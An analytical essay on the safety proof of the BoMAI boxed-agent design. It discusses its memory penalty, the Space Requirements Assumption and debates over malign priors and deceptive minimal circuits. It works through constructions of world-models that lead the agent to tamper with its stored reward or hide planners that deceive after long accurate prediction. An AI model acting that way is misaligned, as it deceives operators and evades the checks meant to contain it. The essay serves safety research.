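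The bound would also allow a weaker penalty and require far fewer episodes if every accurate non-benign model needed at least 1,000 more cells than the true model, instead of just one. The penalty would then have to exclude only models that exceed $\mu$ by that margin, and $\beta = 0.926$ would be small enough for 99 per cent. The penalty would be about 0.11 bits per cell, and the number of episodes would fall from a billion to about 1.1 million. The 2021 version allows much smaller gaps in memory because it measures space as $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of the machine's states. An 11-state machine therefore exceeds a 10-state one by only 0.14 of a cell, and the bound requires a still smaller $\beta$ to exclude models that differ by so little.

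The figure of a billion episodes may be too low in one respect, because it covers only a single rival model, and an agent that plans with only its most probable model may have to discard many rivals in turn. Hutter compares such an agent with one that averages over all its models. For a true model with prior weight $2^{-100}$, the bound on the averaging agent's total expected error is about 69 when it predicts one step ahead. The bound for the agent that uses one model at a time is about $2.7 \times 10^{31}$.

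An example in Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* shows that this difference isn't just an artefact of the proofs. It has $N$ equally weighted models. The true one predicts ones for ever, and each of the others predicts a switch to zeros at a different step. The predictor scores each possible next digit by the best single model for it. At every step until the last switch, some model that hasn't been ruled out predicts a zero, so the predictor gives one and zero equal probability. With 1,000 models, its squared errors add up to about 500, whereas an averaging agent's add up to at most about 7.

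### Whether the limit needs the memory penalty

In discussing *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano doubted that an asymptotic result needed special treatment of the stored-reward model. He argued that a wrong model can mislead the agent only finitely often, and that Cohen's proof already assumed an unlimited number of episodes without corruption of the computer's memory. Cohen answered that his approach didn't rely on trying unsafe actions, because every part of the proof could be seen as making the agent's off-policy predictions benign without testing them.

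The two were discussing the draft of early 2019, so the objection needs testing against the published proof of 2020.

Suppose BoMAI ran with a mild penalty and kept arranging to have its memory altered. In each of those episodes, the stored-reward model would predict a reward of 1 where the operator entered 0.6. By Theorem 3, errors of that size about the agent's own plans must eventually stop, so the attempts must stop too. Theorem 3 requires neither a small $\beta$ nor the Space Requirements Assumption. The memory penalty therefore adds nothing if every attempt fails and the designer only wants the agent to eventually stop trying to tamper.

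Theorem 5 gives more than that, because it concerns the agent's motive. Under a mild penalty, the stored-reward model could remain the most probable model for millions of episodes because no operator looked easy to trick. If a gullible operator then arrived, the agent would try again, and although the total number of attempts is finite, nobody could say how many remained. With a small enough $\beta$, the agent probably never plans with a heavy model, so if the stored-reward model is heavy, the penalty excludes it before the agent tries to trick anyone. Cohen's reply holds for that model, and Ville's inequality makes it stronger than he claimed, since the exclusion applies from the first episode.

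His reply doesn't hold for crude models. A rough version of the stored-reward model could predict what the computer's memory will later hold from a very simple picture of the operator. It may need fewer cells than $\mu$, and the penalty would then favour it. The Space Requirements Assumption doesn't rule it out, because that assumption covers only accurate models. Only experience can rule it out, and the decisive experience may be a failed attempt to tamper. For such models, the 2020 proof relies on the trial and error that Cohen wanted to avoid.

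A smaller $\beta$ gives more protection from accurate non-benign models but lets crude ones survive longer, so the designer has to trade one against the other. The value that keeps heavy models out with 99 per cent confidence is the value used in the example above, where a crude model with a million fewer cells survives for a billion episodes. The exploration rule helps little during that time, because an agent that is almost sure of a crude model expects to learn little about the world from its mentor.

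To cover the early period, Cohen had suggested letting the mentor lead the first $E$ episodes. He split the wait for benign models into two parts. In the 2019 design, the first part ended when slow stored-reward models had used up their spare computing steps, and a large enough $E$ could cover it. The second ended when the most probable model became accurate about the agent's own policy. A larger $E$ could not cover that part, because it also delayed when the agent began to act for itself. Cohen observed that during the second part the agent "has to be confused to be dangerous", and compared it to a self-driving car.

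The comparison is fair for an agent whose confusion makes it clumsy. But a model can be wrong about where its reward comes from and still predict well how people respond to a request. An agent with such a model could make a competent attempt at a pointless scheme.

The 2020 paper offers only "informal claims" about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious. One is that a high probability of eventual safety doesn't arise by accident, and suggests that something pushes the agent towards safety throughout its life. The effect of $\beta$ is evidence against this, since the same penalty favours benign models late in the run and crude ones early on. The other claim, that the mentor can teach the agent that an open door ends the reward, is more persuasive. Such teaching would count against a crude model in which rewards continue after the operator leaves, but it would not refute one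 in which somebody can later overwrite the recorded zeros.

Christiano also argued that a result that holds in the limit is a poor guide to finite time if the agent becomes safe only as it becomes uncompetitive, delivering far too little for the computing it uses. Cohen agreed with the principle but didn't think his design depended on such a shift. Whether the published proof depends on one is determined by the size of the memory gap. If the gap is one cell, the guarantee approaches certainty only as learning slows to a standstill, but if it is thousands of cells, a mild penalty could be enough.

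Cohen expected BoMAI to be useful long before the limit. In the same discussion, he predicted that it would far surpass human performance while still relying on rough models of people, because people manage with very rough models of one another. If he was right, its owners would have a strong reason to use it during the period for which nobody has proved anything about its safety.

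## Whether modelling the outside world takes more memory

The safety proof depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues support it with an informal argument and with data from ten simulated control tasks, but they don't claim to have settled whether it holds.

### The assumption and the intuition behind it

Under the Space Requirements Assumption, every non-benign model that is accurate enough needs more within-episode memory than the true model $\mu$. In symbols, for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$,

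$$P\big[\,\forall i\ \forall \nu:\ \nu \text{ non-benign and } \varepsilon\text{-accurate on-policy after } i \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Space}(\nu) > \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\,\big] = 1$$

This covers every program that anyone could write, after every episode. A single accurate non-benign model that ties with $\mu$ would make it false.

The paper argues that a model has to represent the room to be accurate, so representing outside events as well during the episode must take extra memory cells. The true model can wait until the episode is over to represent those events, but the stored-reward model needs their outcome before it outputs the reward.

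Suppose, as a toy case, that the only thing that varies in the room is the operator's mood, which has 8 possible values. The given-reward model needs 3 binary cells to distinguish them. Suppose also that the operator will alter the recorded reward after the episode if he is in one particular mood and the computer's cabinet is unlocked. The stored-reward model needs the cabinet's state to print the reward, so it must copy that fact to the bounded tape before the episode begins. It now has 16 situations to distinguish and needs 4 cells.

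The result depends on what counts as memory. In the 2020 version, Cohen and colleagues counted only the cells of the bounded tape. A machine can do without a 30-cell tape if it has a separate internal state for every combination of tape contents and head position. That takes about 32 billion times as many states, but the 2020 measure doesn't count them. Any accurate stored-reward model could therefore use the smallest possible tape, so the assumption, read literally, would be false.

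The 2021 version also counts states, adding one cell each time their number doubles. The machine that eliminated its 30 cells now counts as using about 35, so the trick doesn't reduce its penalty.

### What near-perfect accuracy excludes

Many stored-reward models fall outside the assumption because $\varepsilon$-accuracy covers the whole future. Suppose that a model has a 5 per cent chance of someday leading the agent into a tampering attempt that fails. In that attempt, the model would predict a reward of 1 where the operator enters 0.6, so it can't be 0.01-accurate. $\varepsilon$ can also be set as small as desired, because BoMAI's most probable model eventually meets any fixed standard, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ only makes this take longer.

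The models that remain are those whose mistakes the agent's own behaviour never exposes. For example, suppose a model predicts that operators sometimes delete the recorded reward after a controversial answer, unless someone has made a backup. Controversial answers earn high rewards, and asking for a backup doesn't lower them. The agent therefore gives such answers and always asks the operator to make a backup when he leaves. The operator enters a reward of 0.9, as the model predicted, and this continues for ever. If the human mentor never gives controversial answers, mentor-led episodes don't expose the mistake either.

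This agent is pursuing a goal outside the room, and its experience gives it no reason to stop. A backup is harmless, but a model could lead the agent to protect its record in worse ways, such as having the operator keep other people away from the computer. The assumption holds only if all such models take a lot of memory.

### Evidence from ten simulated environments

Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for reinforcement-learning agents, and the solutions posted to its public leaderboard by 3 September 2019. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest memory among those that used a neural network and scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the agent's widest hidden layer, and the size of an environment by the number of values that describe its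 state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, and several other tasks had no agent that qualified.

| Environment | Listed state dimension | Widest layer of the smallest qualifying agent |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
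| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to go with wider layers. The rank correlation between environment size and layer width is about 0.90, where 1 would mean that both follow exactly the same order.

Two of the dimensions appear to be wrong. In Gym's standard versions, Walker2d has 17 values and Ant has 111, many of which are contact forces on the robot's body. Eleven is the figure for Hopper, a one-legged robot from the same family. With the corrected figures, the rank correlation falls only to about 0.85, but the network for by far the largest environment is then narrower than the networks for three much smaller environments.

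The pairs with equal dimensions are more informative. LunarLander and LunarLanderContinuous are the same game, except that the second lets the agent vary the thrust of its engines. The width doubles although the world to model is the same. BipedalWalkerHardcore has the same robot as BipedalWalker but adds obstacles such as stumps and pits, and the width rises fourfold. This pair fits the authors' intuition, since the richer world goes with the wider network. It also shows that the number of values an agent receives is a poor measure of how much world there is to model.

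Layer width is also a rough measure. It reflects what each programmer happened to choose, often a round number, and nobody on the leaderboard was trying to minimise memory. If a network with 64 units solves a task, a smaller one might solve it too. The assumption is about the least memory any program could use, and a list of working programs can't establish that minimum.

These agents are also not known to contain world-models. The file names in the authors' links show that at least five of the ten use methods such as deep Q-learning, in which a network learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what happens next. The data are therefore weak evidence even for the looser claim. The authors call them preliminary and present them mainly to show that the assumption can be tested.

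As a next step, they propose comparing two environments, one of which strictly contains the other, which they say is all their assumption requires. They had found no existing data of this kind in 2020, and the 2021 version still lists the test as something to do. A positive result would be better evidence than the leaderboard, but it wouldn't be enough, because it would only show that predicting a room and its surroundings takes more memory than predicting the room. A dangerous model only has to make the reward depend on the surroundings, even if it predicts them badly.

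### Reusing the simulated operator

The stored-reward model in the toy case needed a fourth cell for the cabinet. Suppose the operator knows whether he locked the cabinet or forgot to, and the agent could ask him. An accurate given-reward model must then predict his reply, so it also has to distinguish 16 situations. Both models now need 4 cells, so the memory penalty is the same for both.

The same is true of anything the operator knows or plans. If he has decided to alter the record when he leaves, a detailed model of the room already includes that decision, because it includes his brain. A stored-reward model can use that information to output a reward of 1.

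David Krueger raised this kind of objection to the earlier penalty on computing time. In his reply on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen conceded that a clever model could reuse the operator's predictions if they were about as accurate as its own. He based his argument instead on outside events that affect later episodes but that the operator never thinks about.

That reply is weaker against the memory version of the objection. Both kinds of model can now work out those events between episodes, when memory use is not penalised. During the episode, the only outside fact the stored-reward model needs is what the computer's memory will later hold. The operator's intentions may be a good guide to that.

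Memory, unlike time, can also be reused, which weakens the intuition. The tape only has to be long enough for the moment when the most cells are in use. Suppose that the state of the room takes up 1,000,000 cells and that the machine needs another 200,000 as scratch space to work out what the operator types. It can then wipe the scratch space and use it to work out what he does after leaving. If this takes 150,000 cells, the stored-reward model fits on the same 1,200,000 cells as the given-reward model. It needs a longer tape only if working out what the operator does after leaving takes more scratch space than working out what he types.

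### Recomputing instead of storing

A machine can also save memory by recomputing intermediate results whenever it needs them. BoMAI's penalty ignores running time during an episode, so this costs the model nothing there. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that recomputation can save far more than anyone had previously shown. Any computation that takes $t$ steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in only

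$$O\big(\sqrt{t \log t}\,\big)$$

cells. The best earlier bound, $t/\log t$, dated from 1975.

Suppose working out the aftermath of an episode takes $10^{15}$ steps. A straightforward simulation might use as many as $10^{15}$ memory cells. Ignoring constant factors, the 1975 method needs about 20 trillion cells, and Williams's method needs about 220 million. A large and complicated outside world therefore doesn't guarantee a large memory gap.

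BoMAI's machines can't take full advantage of this, because recomputing a result means going back to the data it came from. Three kinds of data matter here:

- **The agent's actions.** The machine reads them from a tape that moves in only one direction, so it has to copy earlier ones to the bounded tape if it will need them again. Ten messages of 1,000 characters take 80,000 cells at 8 bits per character.
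- **Random bits.** These also come from a one-way tape. The true model has to reproduce the exact probabilities of what happens in the room, so it must store any random bits that it will use twice. A rough model of the aftermath can use digits from a short formula instead, since the agent's behaviour never tests those probabilities.
- **The state of the outside world.** This is on the unbounded tape, whose head cannot move during an episode. The machine could rebuild it only from the whole history of past actions and random bits, which grows with every episode while the bounded tape stays the same length.

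The one-way tapes therefore block the strongest version of the trick. A stored-reward model can recompute the aftermath in little scratch space, but it must first copy a summary of the relevant outside facts to the bounded tape. The size of the gap then depends on how short that summary can be.

### Crude rules and smaller tapes

The part of the model that covers the outside world can be very short, because a model can be accurate on-policy while being badly wrong about the outside world. Instead of simulating what happens after the door opens, the model that makes the agent ask for backups can use the rule "if the answer was controversial and he hasn't agreed to make a backup, there is a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 0". The simulated operator already remembers both facts, so the model doesn't need to store them separately.

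The rule might need no extra tape, just a few more machine states. If the machine has a million states and the rule adds 20, the 2021 measure rises by about 0.00003 of a cell. The model still uses more memory than it did without the rule, as the assumption requires. But $\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-10{,}433}$ for this difference to halve the model's prior weight. Under the 2020 measure, the difference is zero.

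Modelling the outside world can even take less memory. The following counterexample is an inference from the definitions and does not come from the papers. The true model has to be right about every text the agent could produce, including gibberish. Suppose the screen keeps earlier messages in view, so an accurate model has to store them. A message of 1,000 arbitrary characters takes 8,000 cells. If the message is ordinary English, a good compression method can store it in about 2,000.

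A model could have a tape long enough only for ordinary English. When a message doesn't fit, the model predicts empty observations and rewards of 0 for the rest of the episode. An agent that plans with this model never sends gibberish, because it expects no reward for doing so. If the mentor also writes ordinary English, no observation ever contradicts the model. The shorter tape saves about 6,000 cells per stored message, which leaves plenty of room for a rule about backups. The resulting model is accurate, gives the agent a goal outside the room, and uses less memory than $\mu$.

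A forum commenter had described a similar saving in 2019, in which a model stops simulating actions it doesn't need. Cohen answered that his penalty counted only the computing time for actions the agent takes. That answer doesn't apply to the memory penalty, which counts the whole length of the tape. The true model is penalised for all the cells needed to handle the most demanding text, even if the agent never sends it.

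Whether this refutes the assumption depends on what "benign" means. If contrived features count, nearly every model is benign and the assumption has almost no content. If only natural features count, the model with the rule about backups is non-benign and the assumption appears false.

This is less damaging to the memory penalty than it sounds. Deleting the rule about backups from the small model leaves a model that uses slightly less memory, predicts everything the agent sees equally well, and gives the agent no reason to ask for anything outside the room. The penalty favours this version, as its designers intended. The assumption fails because it relies on comparing every dangerous model with a perfect model of the room, when the relevant comparison is with models that take the same shortcuts.

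Cohen and colleagues suggest that their assumption might follow from other reasonable ones. It might be more promising to assume instead that every dangerous model $\nu$ has a harmless counterpart $\nu'$, which makes the same predictions about what the agent sees and has a higher prior weight. As long as their predictions agree, data can't change the ratio of their weights, so the dangerous model could never become the most probable. This would hold from the first episode, and for inaccurate models as well as accurate ones.

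The counterpart is easy to find when the dangerous part of a model is a separate rule that one can delete, but it may not exist when a model uses the same machinery for two purposes. Another comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that, in practice, a model that trades some accuracy for simplicity might represent the outside world directly and leave out the operator's own picture of it. Such a model would use its simulation of the outside world to predict what the operator expects to happen, and so what he types. Removing the simulation would make those predictions worse, so the version without an outside world would not fit the data as well.

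## Whether simple world-models can contain planners of their own

An accurate world-model of BoMAI's room contains at least one planner, because it has to simulate the operator. This is harmless by itself, since the model outputs the reward that the real operator would enter. A model is dangerous if a simulated reasoner with its own goals decides what the model predicts. Because the agent gives more weight to accurate models, such a reasoner might predict correctly for years and then make a false prediction that leads the agent to do something the reasoner wants.

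Paul Christiano described this problem for Solomonoff's prior in 2016. He and Wei Dai raised it against BoMAI in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in early 2019, when the design still penalised computing time. Several of Cohen's replies rely on that penalty and should be re-examined now that the design penalises memory instead.

### A universe that makes predictions

Christiano's argument starts from programs that nobody would think of as predictors:

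1. Very short programs can simulate rich universes with simple laws. Christiano expected Turing machines with only two to four states to be enough.
2. If such a universe runs for long enough, beings with goals will probably evolve and take control of much of it.
3. Adding a rule that reads a string of symbols from some part of the universe turns the simulation into a world-model. Beings who work out the rule can choose the predictions.
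4. Some of them have a reason to do so, because somebody outside the simulation may be using the predictions to make important decisions.
5. They gain influence by predicting accurately, so they do that until a false prediction is worth more to them than the weight it costs.
6. The simulated universe and its read-out rule together have a shorter description than an honest model of the data.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) supports the early premises with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules but produce complex patterns.

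Christiano defends the sixth premise, the surprising one, by arguing that an honest model of, say, a camera's output has to specify the laws of physics, Earth, that particular camera and the way its sensor turns light into digits. The simulated beings can work out much of this. They can reason that anyone who relies on such a prior probably has computers and an important decision to make, and then concentrate on the data such people would feed into it. Setting aside programs that do nothing interesting, Christiano thought it plausible that these beings hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, a handicap of only 20 to 30 bits.

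Dai raised a similar worry. Because the time penalty disfavours exact simulations of quantum physics, the most probable model might instead be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and invents its own shortcuts for predicting the operator. At some point, that superintelligence would make BoMAI print something that takes over the operator's mind. Cohen gave Dai's comment $120, the largest prize in the thread.

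Dai illustrated the point with a robot stranded on a planet that has no technology, and considered the shortest program that would get it to another star. A program that lists the solution to every engineering problem on the way would be very long. An intelligent program that invents the solutions as it goes could be much shorter. Its goal would probably be something else that requires reaching the star, since far more goals require the journey than consist of it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the operator well might do so in pursuit of another goal.

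### A short law and a long shortcut

Christiano put the advantage of such a reasoner in terms of two lengths. Suppose physics takes $n$ bits to specify, and a fast approximation takes $N$ bits, with $N$ much larger than $n$. The approximation is long because it contains many special tricks. With invented figures of 1,000 and 100,000 bits, a prior that penalises both length and time faces these choices:

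| World-model | Program length | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Exact physics | 1,000 bits | Very long |
| Fast approximation, written out in full | 100,000 bits | Short |
| Simulated reasoner who derives the approximation | 1,000 bits plus the reasoner | Short once derived |

The reasoner has to store the $n$ bits that single out the right physics. It can work out the other 99,000 bits from that physics, so they add nothing to the memory penalty.

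Cohen thought the comparison was unfair because the reasoner can learn from data, while the prior is set before any data arrives. Christiano answered that the reasoner's advantage does not come from data. A physicist, for example, can tell that an approximation is good by comparing it with the underlying equations, before checking any predictions.

Cohen's better reply was that a program without goals could do the same work. It would contain the laws of physics and a procedure that searches for the best fast approximation to them, and the procedure would add only a fixed number of bits to the program's length. Christiano agreed that such a program is short but objected that searching through all possible approximations would take far too long. He asked Cohen for a clever procedure that no reasoner with goals would beat on both length and speed. Cohen had no complete algorithm to offer, but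 he expected one to exist because the algorithms that have proved most useful to humanity tend to have short descriptions.

Christiano later noted that part of this exchange was based on his misunderstanding of a detail of Cohen's prior. The comparison still matters for any prior that penalises preparation only lightly. Its outcome depends on whether the most compact kind of intelligence has goals, and both sides had only intuition to support their answers.

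### What deception adds to the bill

Cohen also argued that a deceiver has to do extra computation. Suppose the aliens would use algorithm A to predict the operator. Algorithm B simulates the aliens, lets them choose A, runs A, and works out when to deceive. B is therefore slower than A.

Dai accepted that B is slower but thought it might be shorter, for the reason the robot illustrates. Whether the extra time matters depends on $\beta$. Suppose exact physics takes $10^{15}$ steps per episode and gains 0.1 bits of evidence per episode on its rivals. To catch up within a thousand episodes, its time penalty can be at most about 100 bits, which requires a $\beta$ of about $1 - 7\times10^{-14}$. At that setting, a planner that takes two billion steps where A takes one billion is penalised by only an extra ten-thousandth of a bit, which a saving of one bit in program length would outweigh.

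Cohen expected the slowdown to be large because general-purpose machinery does a given job less well than machinery built for it. For example, a universal machine needs many steps to imitate one step of another machine. He was 97 per cent confident that running a predictor on a virtual machine inside a simulated world would at least double its running time, and 75 per cent confident that simulating the evolution of life would slow the predictor down egregiously.

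Christiano suggested a way round this, in which the simulated physics might contain a bug that lets its inhabitants run code directly on the underlying machine. Cohen's design prevents this because each world-model is a Turing machine with a fixed list of rules, and its inhabitants cannot add to the list. Dai then suggested a model whose rules already include the predictor's most heavily used parts. Cohen answered that each built-in part makes the program longer, and that building in all of them produces A with deception added, which is longer than A alone. But a commenter pointed out that building in only the innermost part of one loop would recover nearly all the lost time. Cohen asked for an example of such a loop and did not get one. His argument is strong for the two extremes, a whole evolved universe and a fully built-in predictor, but much weaker for the cases in between.

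A deceptive world-model may not have to lose any accuracy either. Another commenter described a model that correctly predicts the reward for everything the human mentor might do. For other actions, it predicts whatever serves its hidden planner, except that its prediction is correct for the action it gives the highest reward. Suppose the mentor's best action would earn 0.7, an excellent answer 0.8, and a message that serves the hidden planner 0.75. The model predicts 0.7, 0 and 0.75 respectively. The agent sends the message and the operator enters 0.75, so every prediction that gets tested is correct.

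Cohen replied that if the planner picks the message for its effects outside the room, the model has to simulate those effects, and the 2019 design's assumption about wasted computation rules the model out as too slow. If the planner picks the message for some other reason, Cohen argued, the model is benign. The commenter accepted this, but the reply depends on the 2019 design, in which the time taken to simulate those effects counts against the model.

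### The debate about minimal circuits

Cohen's comparison of A with B resembles an idea from Christiano's 2018 forum post *Open question*. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", his word for a planner that performs well only because this serves its own ends. If a daemon repeatedly works out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit can skip that step and simply predict well. He therefore suspected that selecting only for efficient computation would exclude daemons, but he saw an obstacle to proving it. If someone cryptographically scrambled the daemon's circuit, no efficient procedure could extract the smaller, harmless circuit from it. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it.

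Evan Hubinger argued the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Suppose the quickest way to solve some family of tasks is to train a model on the data provided and then run it, and the quickest training method favours simple models. Suppose the simplest good model for one of these tasks is deceptive. On that task, the smallest circuit for the whole family performs the training, finds the deceptive model and runs it. The circuit is efficient, but nothing makes it search for efficient models, so any safety that efficiency provides does not extend to the model it finds.

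A commenter doubted the first supposition, arguing that people train models because they cannot write down the answer, whereas the fastest program would already have it built in. Hubinger replied that with enough tasks, storing an answer for each would be less efficient than learning. For example, a method that moves downhill is hard to beat at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped curve. The commenter still expected good built-in heuristics to do better. Someone else observed that the formal proof does not use the assumption about searching for models. It shows that a family of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists exactly when a single such task exists. The proof therefore connects two open questions, and the case for deception depends on how plausible Hubinger's suppositions are.

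### One best model against a crowd

An agent that averages over all its world-models gives every planner in them influence in proportion to its weight. Cohen thought a team of planners with between 2 and 10 per cent of the posterior could take over the world this way. BoMAI plans with only the most probable model, so planners in different models cannot combine their weight. If 50 planner models hold 0.2 per cent each and an honest model holds 1 per cent, BoMAI uses the honest model, even though the planners together have ten times its weight.

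Christiano did not see how this helped. Many models fit the data about equally well, and one may be selected only because it happens to be slightly easier to compress. Choosing the best model is then much like drawing one at random from the prior, so if most of the prior's weight is on planners, the selected model will probably be a planner.

Both points seem right, but they concern different situations. Using one model protects against a group of individually weak planners. It doesn't help if planners hold most of the weight, and it gives complete control to a planner that happens to be the most probable model. In Christiano's picture, planners with 10 per cent of the weight would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of supplying that model, and BoMAI may change its model many times as data arrive.

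Cohen estimated that planners had perhaps a one in five chance of dominating the early draft. He called that "very high" for practical purposes and conceded the point. He put it no higher because he thought a planner's program must specify, in addition to the elegant prediction method the planner would be using, a universe that produces planners and in which they happen to have the right goals.

### Whether any penalty is both safe and useful

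Dai asked which model would be selected as the designer makes the time penalty milder. A very harsh penalty selects a model that copies random bits, and a milder one selects fast, crude predictors. Dai expected that relaxing the penalty further would eventually select a directly coded artificial reasoner, and then perhaps a universe with evolved life. There might be a range of penalties for which the best model is a good prediction algorithm with no reasoner inside. But he knew of no argument that such a range exists, or that an agent with a penalty in that range could answer a question as hard as how to build a safe, unrestricted AGI.

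Cohen advised starting with a harsh penalty and relaxing it. Dai pointed out that someone who doesn't know where the safe range ends can still overshoot it, and that finding the end by trial and error would not be safe.

He then noticed that time alone has much the same effect as relaxing the penalty, because slower but more accurate models eventually overtake faster ones at any positive $\beta$. A harsher penalty seems only to delay when planners become competitive. Cohen replied by pointing to the order of the quantifiers in the theorem, under which a single value of $\beta$ works against all the infinitely many models. That resolves the worry for models that stay accurate, but not for a planner that predicts well for a million episodes and then deceives the agent. As Christiano said in the same thread, the theorem is consistent with simulated aliens causing trouble any finite number of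 times.

Cohen gave another argument for optimism, which he called "shady". If the agent considered only models that take at most $k$ steps, the most accurate of these could replace the truth in the proof, and the agent would become both benign and useful much sooner. He added that if this failed at a safe value of $\beta$, the agent would be useless rather than dangerous. But the most accurate model within $k$ steps might itself be a planner with a good shortcut, so the argument assumes much of what Dai was asking about.

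His most concrete proposal was to raise the agent's computing allowance gradually. The designer first sets $\beta$ low enough to be safe. After the agent has seen enough data for human-level performance, it ignores every model with a budget below $s$ steps per episode. The penalty on the first $s$ steps then no longer favours one model over another, because it applies equally to all the remaining models. The designer starts with $s = 1$, multiplies it by a constant $\alpha$ each episode, and stops when the agent reaches human level.

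Suppose a harmless model with human-level performance needs a million steps, and its deceptive counterpart needs two million. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the allowance rises from about 971,000 to about 1,456,000, which is enough for only the harmless model. If the designer tripled the allowance each episode, it might go from 900,000 to 2,700,000, which is enough for both. Increasing it by half each episode is also fast enough to be practical, since the allowance reaches $10^{15}$ steps in about 85 episodes.

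The proposal works only if every deceptive model is slower than its harmless counterpart by at least a known factor, and $\alpha$ is smaller than that factor. Nobody has measured this factor. Cohen said that he needed to think more carefully about what would happen, and that the range of possible designs was large.

### Whether the inhabitants could find the output

In a 2021 reply, Cohen disputed the third premise of Christiano's 2016 argument. A Turing machine never reads its output tape, and the instructions for writing on it are separate from those that run the simulated universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. The inhabitants could understand their physics completely and still not know which events the machine records on its output tape. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten states has 80 output instructions with three options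 each, which gives $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

The inhabitants could infer that if someone is still running their universe, its output must have matched the data so far. Cohen argued that this gives them a reason to change nothing, since the natural course of events has matched so far. An attempt at deception would probably end the simulation as soon as it failed.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants do not have to identify the true rule. They can disregard the vast majority of rules, which produce garbage, and write their message in many of the places that the remaining rules read, such as the most energetic events in the universe or the region where it began. An honest model also needs a rule for reading its output, and very few rules read one particular camera. He suggested, for illustration, that one rule in $2^{1000}$ reads that camera and one in $2^{600}$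 reads the most energetic events, which would give the inhabitants an advantage of 400 bits.

Those figures are not evidence, but Christiano is right that the planners' difficulty matters only in comparison with the honest model's. Cohen's objection also seems weaker for BoMAI than for Solomonoff's prior, though this is an inference, not a point made in the exchange. A BoMAI world-model has to respond to the agent's actions, or it could not predict a conversation. The actions must therefore enter the simulated universe as events that its ordinary laws do not explain. These events depend on an agent that plans with the model's predictions, so they would give the inhabitants some evidence about where their output goes. In 2019, Cohen himself had imagined planners with input and output channels they could recognise. The rules that connect such channels make the program longer, but an honest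 model needs similar rules.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computer can run Solomonoff's prior, so beings inside a computer program cannot use it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter on the post replied that planners need only a more efficient way of predicting the same data, and that most problems have solutions that differ greatly in efficiency. For BoMAI, a planner therefore has to use less of whatever the prior penalises than competing honest models do.

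*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes another doubt about the argument, one that its writer, a former sceptic, has come to question somewhat. If a good reasoner takes seriously the possibility that it lives in a simulation, perhaps people should too, in which case the prior is correct and nobody has attacked it. One reader of the post thought the problem was more about how an agent should decide than what it should believe, since an agent could refuse to do what hypothetical simulators want. BoMAI cannot refuse, because it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

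Cohen has continued to reject Christiano's argument. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One is Christiano's, which they call the "Cartesian Demon Argument", and most of the six involve a subroutine within the learner. Their conclusion is somewhat relevant to world-models, because Cohen said in 2019 that imitators and world-models are both predictors and about equally likely to contain daemons. But an imitator acts out its predictions, whereas BoMAI searches its predictions for the highest reward, so a few false predictions among billions could decide what BoMAI does.

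### Planning between episodes under the memory penalty

The 2020 design removes the penalty that Cohen's replies relied on, because it does not penalise computation between episodes. A world-model could use that time to simulate a universe from its beginning until life evolved and a civilisation worked out how to predict the operator. The design would penalise such a world-model only for the length of its program.

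The following analysis works from the published design and does not come from the papers. It treats one episode as follows:

1. Between episodes, the planner studies physics and the operator on the unbounded tape and derives a compact predictor of the room.
2. It copies the predictor, with the current state of the room, to the bounded tape.
3. The episode starts and the planner, which is on the unbounded tape, freezes. The predictor turns actions into observations and rewards.
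4. When the episode ends, the planner wakes up, sees which actions the agent took, and prepares for the next episode.

The planner itself takes up no within-episode memory, but the predictor does, including its code. The time penalty has no such cost, and it changes Christiano's comparison. Suppose again that the fast approximation is 100,000 bits long, and that it needs a million cells of working space. A model with the approximation built into its rules needs only the working space. A planner's program might be 1,500 bits long, but it has to put the 100,000 bits on the tape, so it needs 1,100,000 cells. If each bit of program halves the prior weight, the comparison depends on $\beta$:

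| β | Penalty per cell | Model with the higher prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | Planner, by about 83,000 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | Built-in approximation, by 1,500 bits |
| 7.9 × 10⁻³³ | 107 bits | Built-in approximation, by about 10.6 million bits |

The threshold is a $\beta$ of about one half, where a bit is penalised equally on the tape and in the program. Below that, the penalty is harsher, and deriving a shortcut and carrying it into the episode is no longer an advantage. The 2021 version also penalises states, which adds at most about six cells to the built-in model and hardly changes these figures. The tiny values of $\beta$ that the safety proof may require therefore also offer some protection against planners.

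This protection is incomplete because running time is also unpenalised during the episode. A planner might put a small reasoner on the bounded tape, use it to work out each part of the approximation when needed, then wipe the cells and reuse them. If the reasoner fits in fewer than 100,000 cells, the planner recovers some of its advantage, but nobody knows how small a competent reasoner can be.

With a mild penalty, the planner's closest rival is the program Cohen described, which contains physics and a search procedure without goals. Both put the same predictor on the bounded tape, so the memory penalty is the same for both, and the planner does its extra thinking while computation isn't penalised. Christiano's argument about minimal circuits fails here for the same reason, since going straight to the answer "yes" saves gates or steps but may not save any tape cells. The outcome then depends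 on which program is shorter, which Dai and Cohen disagreed about.

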